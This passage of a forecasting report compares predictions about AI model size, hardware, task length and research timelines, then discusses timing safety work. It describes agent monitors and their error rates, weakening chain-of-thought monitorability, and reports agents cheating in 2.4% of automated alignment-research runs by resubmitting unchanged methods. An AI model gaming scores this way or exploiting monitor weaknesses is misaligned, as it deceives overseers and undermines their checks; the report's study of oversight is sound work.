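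The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast. LMSYS measured total output, while Nesov's limit concerns the speed each user gets. In a model with 61 layers, a token makes about 122 trips between chips, so a pass of 37.5 milliseconds leaves 0.3 milliseconds for each trip and its associated work. A good network can carry a small message much faster than that. The formula doesn't show whether it can carry a very large model's traffic quickly enough, which is an engineering question.

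Memory also affects cost even when a model's weights fit easily. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 has up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput per chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights take up about 6% of a GB200 rack's memory. The GB300 also has 1.5 times the 4-bit compute, but SemiAnalysis attributes the outsized gain to the extra memory.

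### The models of 2026

Leading American companies rarely publish the size of their models. Most of the figures below come from 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) also reports Kimi K3's size, and 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) covers Grok 5, the next model from Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model | Total parameters | Status and basis |
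|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Released April 2026, developer's figure |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Released July 2026, developer's figure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 8 trillion | Released, industry estimate cited by the Financial Times |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | Unreleased, Musk's figures for two models in training |
| ByteDance's next model | Up to 10 trillion | In training |
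| Alibaba's next model | 5–10 trillion | Planned |
| A future DeepSeek model | 8 trillion | Planned |

The estimate for Mythos 5 is close to the predicted 10 trillion parameters. But Nesov's calculation draws on a paper from May 2026, so its figure for that year is more an estimate of the present than a forecast. In late 2025 he suggested that Google and Anthropic might have flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026 or the start of 2027. None of the figures in the table is that large.

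Outsiders can't yet measure closed models well enough to settle the question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated their size from how many questions about obscure facts they answered correctly, using a method calibrated on 93 open models. Benjamin and Lawrence checked the first version of the paper and found that the code raised small models' scores, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Their corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. They take the difference as evidence against the original method and don't present 1.5 trillion as the model's true size. The revised paper's ranges extend about threefold in either direction, so a central estimate of 3 trillion would have a range of about 1 to 9 trillion.

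Grok 5 is a clearer test. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that Musk had announced a 6-trillion-parameter model for early 2026, twice the size of Grok 3 and 4. Nesov thought the company might manage this because it had enough new racks for its relatively few users. By early December, Grok 5 still hadn't come out. According to 凤凰网, engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and inference. The same data centre supplies Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Having enough hardware to serve a large model evidently didn't guarantee that the model would be ready.

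The late-2025 forecast was that a shortage of racks would keep a relatively small GPT-5 as OpenAI's flagship until mid or late 2026. OpenAI would then catch up briefly before falling behind again until 2028 or 2029. GPT-6 Astra trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. This fits the predicted catch-up, but it is too early to test the rest of the forecast.

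Unlike the forecast, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the small size of models after GPT-4 to a surge in demand following ChatGPT's release, which gave companies a reason to train smaller, cheaper-to-run models on more text. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used more training compute than Llama 2 70B with the same number of parameters. Small servers and heavy demand would both keep models small, so the shrinkage alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

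The growth of Chinese models is evidence against jumps in model size. The largest open ones went from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters in December 2024 to 1.6 trillion and then 2.8 trillion by July 2026. They grew about 2.5-fold a year in modest steps, and the companies that built them couldn't freely buy Nvidia's new racks. 虎嗅网 attributes DeepSeek's larger ambitions to two rounds of outside funding, which were set to bring in nearly $15 billion, and to agents, which need a broad range of skills.

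### Cotra's forecast from task length

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, that estimated when companies would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Its main estimates multiply the compute a model uses per second of experience, the number of training examples, and the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

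Cotra considered three ranges of horizons, from one second to about 17 minutes, from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and from 12 days to about 32 years. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so a model of the same size needs a thousand times as much compute for each move to the next range. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years. AI should therefore master short tasks first and much longer ones years later.

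METR's measurements allow a rough check. If developers used all the growth in training compute to lengthen the time horizon, and none to make models larger, the horizon would double about every five months and take 2.4 years to rise 50-fold. METR's estimates of the actual doubling time have fallen from seven months to 3.6, and the 50-fold rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than two years.

The comparison is loose, because METR measures how long a task takes people, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for useful feedback. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback at every token, but some of what it learns carries over to tasks that take people hours. Cotra allowed for this by giving 20% weight to the short-horizon estimate. In 2022, Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because short-horizon training had come to seem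 more promising. The digit-labelling experiments of Hilton and colleagues likewise suggest that a longer horizon may at first add little to the training a model needs.

The predicted order holds within software, but this is weak evidence for the forecasts because almost any theory would put short programming tasks before long ones. The order fails across fields. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for decades, while the best models still failed nearly half of the everyday digital tasks in *EverydayBench*. A mathematical proof takes people far longer than an office errand, but AI may have managed the proof first because a computer can check it.

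### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible.

| Input | Largest run by 2030, central estimate (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ | Delays at particular sites, but the largest sites keep growing |
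| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | Shortage, with steep rises in memory prices |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | No general stall, but a shortage of hard practice tasks and robot recordings |
| Latency (delays within and between chips) | 1 × 10³¹ | No run near the limit |

Judging by today's shortages, chips and power should swap places in Epoch AI's ranking. Epoch AI did identify HBM and advanced packaging, both now scarce, as the main obstacles to making more chips. But the 2026 shortage came largely from demand for inference, which the study didn't forecast in detail. The ranking could still prove right for training in 2030.

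Power has been easier to obtain than the study suggested, at least at single sites. It projected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest site already has about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, and if the record keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it will pass 5 gigawatts in 2028. The projected total of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP also looks attainable. Lee's projection for Microsoft's Wisconsin site implies a three-month run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. Reaching the total three years later would require 2.4-fold annual growth, which is slower than the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in compute at the largest site.

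Epoch AI and Nesov disagree most about data. Nesov expects a shortage from 2027, while Epoch AI put the data limit ten times higher than the power limit. Epoch AI's study counted images, audio and video as possible substitutes for text, which greatly enlarges the supply. If video teaches a language model much less per token than text does, Nesov's date will be closer to correct.

Even a perfect ranking of these limits would be of little help in predicting which ability arrives first, because all four restrict the size of a training run, and any of them would delay every ability that depends on a larger run.

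### Surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about AI's ability to do 39 tasks. The combined answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's. The two software forecasts look sound, since AI agents now finish programming tasks that take a person a week.

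The researchers wrongly expected AI to be able to wire a new house before it solved a mathematics problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. They thought such a solution was more than 20 years away, but OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems in under three, and no robot can yet wire a house. The researchers seem to have judged mathematics by how hard it is for people. A forecast based on the supply of training data, or on how easily a program can check the answer, would have put the two tasks in the right order.

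Wording can also change the dates by decades. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. This 69-year difference between nearly equivalent questions is larger than most of the gaps between milestones, so the order of answers to differently worded questions is not very informative.

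The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That solution need not change the dates much, because the milestone depends on the last occupation in which AI outperforms these professionals, which may be one where success is hard to check.

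### Order and dates scored separately

A forecast can get the order right and the dates wrong, or the reverse.

| Forecast | Order | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov (2025): larger flagship models as new racks spread | Partly right, but open models grew without the racks | Too early for Grok 5, and probably for models with tens of trillions of parameters |
| Cotra (2020): short tasks before long ones | Right within software, wrong across fields | Too late for long software tasks |
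| Epoch AI (2024): power, then chips, data and latency | Chips are scarcer than power today, but the test is 2030 | On course |
| Grace and colleagues (2024): house wiring before the hardest mathematics | Wrong | More than 20 years too late for mathematics |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026): one broad milestone | None given | Open |

Models have probably grown more slowly than Nesov expected in 2025, but they could do long software tasks and hard mathematics sooner than Cotra or the surveyed researchers expected. Developers used reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to get more out of models of a given size than people forecasting from size or training compute expected. Tying forecasts for these tasks to the next generation of racks is therefore likely to give dates that are too late.

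## What the order means for the timing of safety work

Safety work takes time, so researchers and lawmakers need to know which ability will come next and how early they will see it coming. New hardware usually gives them years of warning, but a new training method may give them only months.

### How much notice each kind of change gives

Companies take about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to Epoch AI. Satellites can photograph the construction, so outsiders can estimate a site's capacity long before it opens. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, for example, to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site.

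Chip and memory companies announce their plans more than a year before products ship. Nvidia described its Rubin racks in March 2025 and planned to ship them in the second half of 2026. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, published the standard for Rubin's memory in April 2025. Such plans are a better guide to dates than to specifications, since Nvidia later raised Rubin's bandwidth by about 70%.

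AI may shorten some of these lead times. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that moving a library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight. Faster design wouldn't speed up the construction of factories, power lines and buildings.

Outsiders get much less notice of a training method. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI saw its first convincing results from reasoning models in mid-2023. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so its staff had more than a year to prepare, while outsiders had little more than press rumours to go on. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

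| Change | Lead time | Who can see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt data centre | About two years | Anyone with satellite images |
| New generation of chips and memory | Between one and three years | Anyone who follows the companies' announcements |
| New training method | Over a year inside OpenAI, four months from its release to DeepSeek's | Mainly the developer's staff |
| Software update | Days or weeks | Only the developer |

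### A worked example

Suppose that running agents on much larger models at an ordinary price requires large numbers of Rubin racks. Microsoft had a GB200 rack running 14 months before OpenAI released its first model trained partly on GB200 racks. If the first Rubin racks started running in October 2026 and the same delay applies, this ability would arrive in December 2027, 33 months after Nvidia described the Rubin racks.

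Testing a finished model can be quick. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. One early version, which OpenAI had supplied with some safeguards switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Three weeks was therefore enough to change the model, but this did not include time to develop the tests, which SecureBio already had.

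Building a new test takes longer. METR warned in May 2026 that its longest measurements were unreliable, and then needed roughly half a year to add longer tasks. This is difficult partly because people have to do the tasks too. If two people each attempt 30 week-long tasks, they need 60 working weeks between them. That would cost $360,000 at $150 an hour, the rate researchers were paid in one recent Anthropic study.

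Laws vary the most in how long they take. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect a year after its introduction in January 2025. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start for December 2027 |
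|---|---|---|
| Run an existing test | 3 weeks | November 2027 |
| Build a new test and run it | 7 months | May 2027 |
| Pass a law as fast as California | 12 months | December 2026 |
| Pass a law as fast as New York | 22 months | February 2026 |
| Pass a law as fast as the EU | 52 months | August 2023 |

Someone who acted on Nvidia's March 2025 announcement would have had time for every safety measure except an EU law. But a team that began building a new test for reasoning models when OpenAI released o1-preview would have finished in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek made R1 available for anyone to download.

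The hardware timetable is also a poor guide to when a capability will first be demonstrated. It is most useful for risks that grow with the number of users or agents, such as mass fraud or large volumes of unreviewed code. If a single capable system could do serious harm, delaying safety work until the hardware for wide deployment is installed would be too late, because a developer can run one system long before it can serve millions of customers.

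### Which safety work each ability calls for

**Long-running agents** need oversight of their actions. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone looks. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describe a common safeguard. A second model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block anything that looks harmful. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds audits before release and investigations after an incident.

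Longer tasks make monitoring harder even if agents behave no worse. Wu and colleagues recorded coding agents taking an average of 157 rounds per task. If a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 15% of tasks of that length and 79% of tasks ten times as long.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks that agents can finish become ten times longer in a year. Monitors might therefore need a tenfold lower error rate each year to keep the number of interruptions per task constant. This estimate is rough because METR measures how long a task takes people, not how many actions an agent takes.

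**As the number of agents grows**, people will need more capacity to review their work. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 through 2027. They assume that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits chip production, convert projected HBM shipments into GB300-equivalents, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. *The Epoch Brief* reports the result as 30 to 170 million agents using leading models, or almost 2 billion using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

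An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time employees. The agents using leading models could therefore do the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with around 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

These figures are for capacity, and the number of agents in use will probably be lower. Companies also need chips for training, and Li and Bye note that construction delays could keep some chips idle and that demand may not grow fast enough. Power could be one source of delay. If each chip ran the 57.5 DeepSeek agents that AgentPerf measured on a GB300, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. At AgentPerf's 940 watts per chip, the chips alone would draw 31 GW. Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is about the same, but it includes cooling and other equipment.

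Even 30 million agents would produce far more work than people could read. If monitors flagged one hour of agent work in 10,000 and a person took 15 minutes to check each flag, about 3,000 full-time reviewers could keep up. If monitors flagged one hour in 100, more than 300,000 reviewers would be needed.

AI monitors will have to do most of the reading, and they will compete with agents for chips. A monitor that reads a session after it ends processes each token once. This is mostly prefill, so it needs compute. A monitor that approves every action in advance has to follow the session as it grows, so it needs its own KV cache and uses memory much as the agent does.

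These two kinds of review may become scarce at different rates. Capacity for agent work has been growing faster than compute, and in the year Li measured, the compute available per potential agent fell by more than 40%. If operators fill that capacity with agents, reading every session afterwards will take a growing share of their compute. Smaller monitors would use less compute but might miss more.

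Larger models may weaken a safeguard that developers rely on today. A monitor can search a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their visible reasoning as developers scale them up. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

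Developers therefore need other ways to oversee models before much larger ones become common. New racks make large models cheaper to serve, so developers can roughly estimate the deadline from hardware plans. The real deadline could be earlier, because better training can make a model more capable without making it larger.

### Can AI speed up safety research in time?

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argue in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) that governments and funders should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels.

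This approach works only if someone can identify the important technologies in advance and change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

Hardware is an imprecise way to change the order in which capabilities arrive, because the same chips can run an agent or the monitor that checks it. Training data and automatic tests are more specific to particular capabilities. Coding improved quickly partly because programs could check the results, so funders might speed up safety research by paying for good tests of safety problems.

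Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show what such tests make possible. They studied ten ways a model can misbehave, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU.

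Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but none on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

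The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

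Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so its score probably includes some luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

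Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. These runs used fixed tests and hidden data. Cheating may be harder to spot where people have to judge the results themselves.

No such tests exist for choosing what to work on. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident about which they preferred. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

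Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been little better than chance.

These scores may understate what both people and models can do. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores or change which proposals the researchers prefer.

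Models do better at planning experiments once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research tasks, and the same coding agent carried out the experiments each of them designed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's score with 2.3 times less compute, though the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores show no such acceleration.

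The tasks in *TasteVal* are typical of AI research in general, so this skill could speed up work on new capabilities as much as safety work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that both face a similar limit. It compared over 90,000 research proposals, which models wrote from literature available in 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose many of the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers thought the models' proposals were less likely to succeed.

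AI help has therefore arrived in time for safety problems that researchers can already measure. It doesn't yet help them decide which future risks matter or whether a model truly intends to deceive, questions that Baig and colleagues consider an important part of safety research. Building more tests would make some of these problems measurable, so that AI could help with them too. It would also let developers reduce misbehaviour faster without speeding up everything else.

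### Why compute thresholds give less warning than before

Several laws use training compute as an early sign of a powerful model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can predict a training run's compute before it starts, so these rules can apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

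Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that training-compute thresholds stop working if developers improve models mainly by using more compute for inference. A model below the threshold might then match a larger one when it runs for longer. Its training compute would no longer show what it can do, because that would depend on how much inference compute users give it later.

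The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem show how large the mismatch could be. They worked for up to 880,000 hours in total. If each had written 35 tokens a second with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, the operations on weights would have come to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. OpenAI's model is probably larger, but even 100 times as much compute would be below the threshold, so adding inference to the count wouldn't catch a case like this.

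Heavy inference also has a safety advantage, because it makes a new ability expensive at first. Ord expects this to reduce the impact of the first human-level models, since their owners could run fewer copies. The delay may be short, though. If the cost of a fixed level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in 1.8 years, and one that costs ten times too much in under 11 months.

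Ord is less certain about the effects of using inference during training, for example to produce better answers for the next model to learn from. This might make larger training runs worthwhile again, and thresholds would then regain some of their value. It might also let AI systems repeatedly improve their successors, which would leave outsiders less time to react.

Fixed thresholds will also cover more and more models. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators would have to review about seven times as many models, or raise the threshold and miss smaller models that use a lot of inference.

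Peak compute is also an imperfect measure of chips, because training software typically achieves 35–50% of it when engineers have tuned the software well and as little as 10–20% when they haven't. Different types of chip are even harder to compare. Groq's LPU has no HBM and keeps its data in memory on the processor itself, which can deliver about 150 terabytes a second. The LPU would score zero on a statistic that counts only HBM bandwidth, and it might also score zero under an export rule that caps the bandwidth between a processor and separate memory chips.

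Forecasters could instead track each chip architecture separately and ask what limits its design, its manufacture and its use in data centres. The supply of Cerebras' wafer-sized processors, for instance, depends partly on a special manufacturing process at TSMC, while Nvidia's chips lose much of their potential to idle time. Forecasters would then know which advance to watch for with each architecture. Nvidia's chips will probably remain dominant until about 2028, so a single trend line should cause only small errors before then.

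### Preparing without a predicted order

Safety work doesn't always need a forecast of which capability comes next. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They therefore favour reforming institutions.

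Some forms of resilience are useful whichever ability arrives first, so they don't depend on forecasts of the order, which have a mixed record. Fixing software flaws quickly helps against both human and AI attackers, and a good system for reporting incidents can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

Uncertainty about when an ability will arrive is another reason to start early. Suppose that being a month late with a safeguard is ten times as bad as being a month early. Waiting another month is then worthwhile only while the chance that the ability has already arrived is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The safeguard should be ready by the time the chance reaches that level, well before the most likely arrival date.

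In the example of agents on Rubin racks, if the forecast is a bell curve centered on December 2027 with a standard deviation of six months, the safeguard should be ready about eight months earlier, in April 2027. If the standard deviation is a year, the safeguard should have been ready in August 2026. A more uncertain forecast is therefore a reason to prepare sooner, provided that being late is much worse than being early.

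Preparing for everything would still be too expensive, and general measures can't replace specific ones. An organisation with excellent backups still needs a monitor if it lets agents send payments. Hardware plans remain useful for deciding how much review capacity to build and when.

The abilities of closed models are a more reliable warning of what open models will soon be able to do. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. When a closed model shows a new hacking skill, defenders can expect that anyone will be able to download a similar model within months. That may be enough time to fix important software or build a test, but not to pass a law.

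### Developers choose part of the order

When the public gets an ability increasingly depends on decisions about safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

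No forecast based on hardware could have predicted that delay, because the model already existed. Release dates are therefore becoming a worse guide to what developers can do. Outside testers would get earlier warning if they could examine both models that a company has not yet decided whether to release and models it keeps for its own use. An unreleased agent can still act on the company's systems or help build its successor.

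Withholding a model gives others time to prepare, but only until a competitor releases something similar. For cybersecurity, the recent lag of open models suggests that one company acting alone could gain a few months. An agreement among developers or governments could extend this delay. Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.
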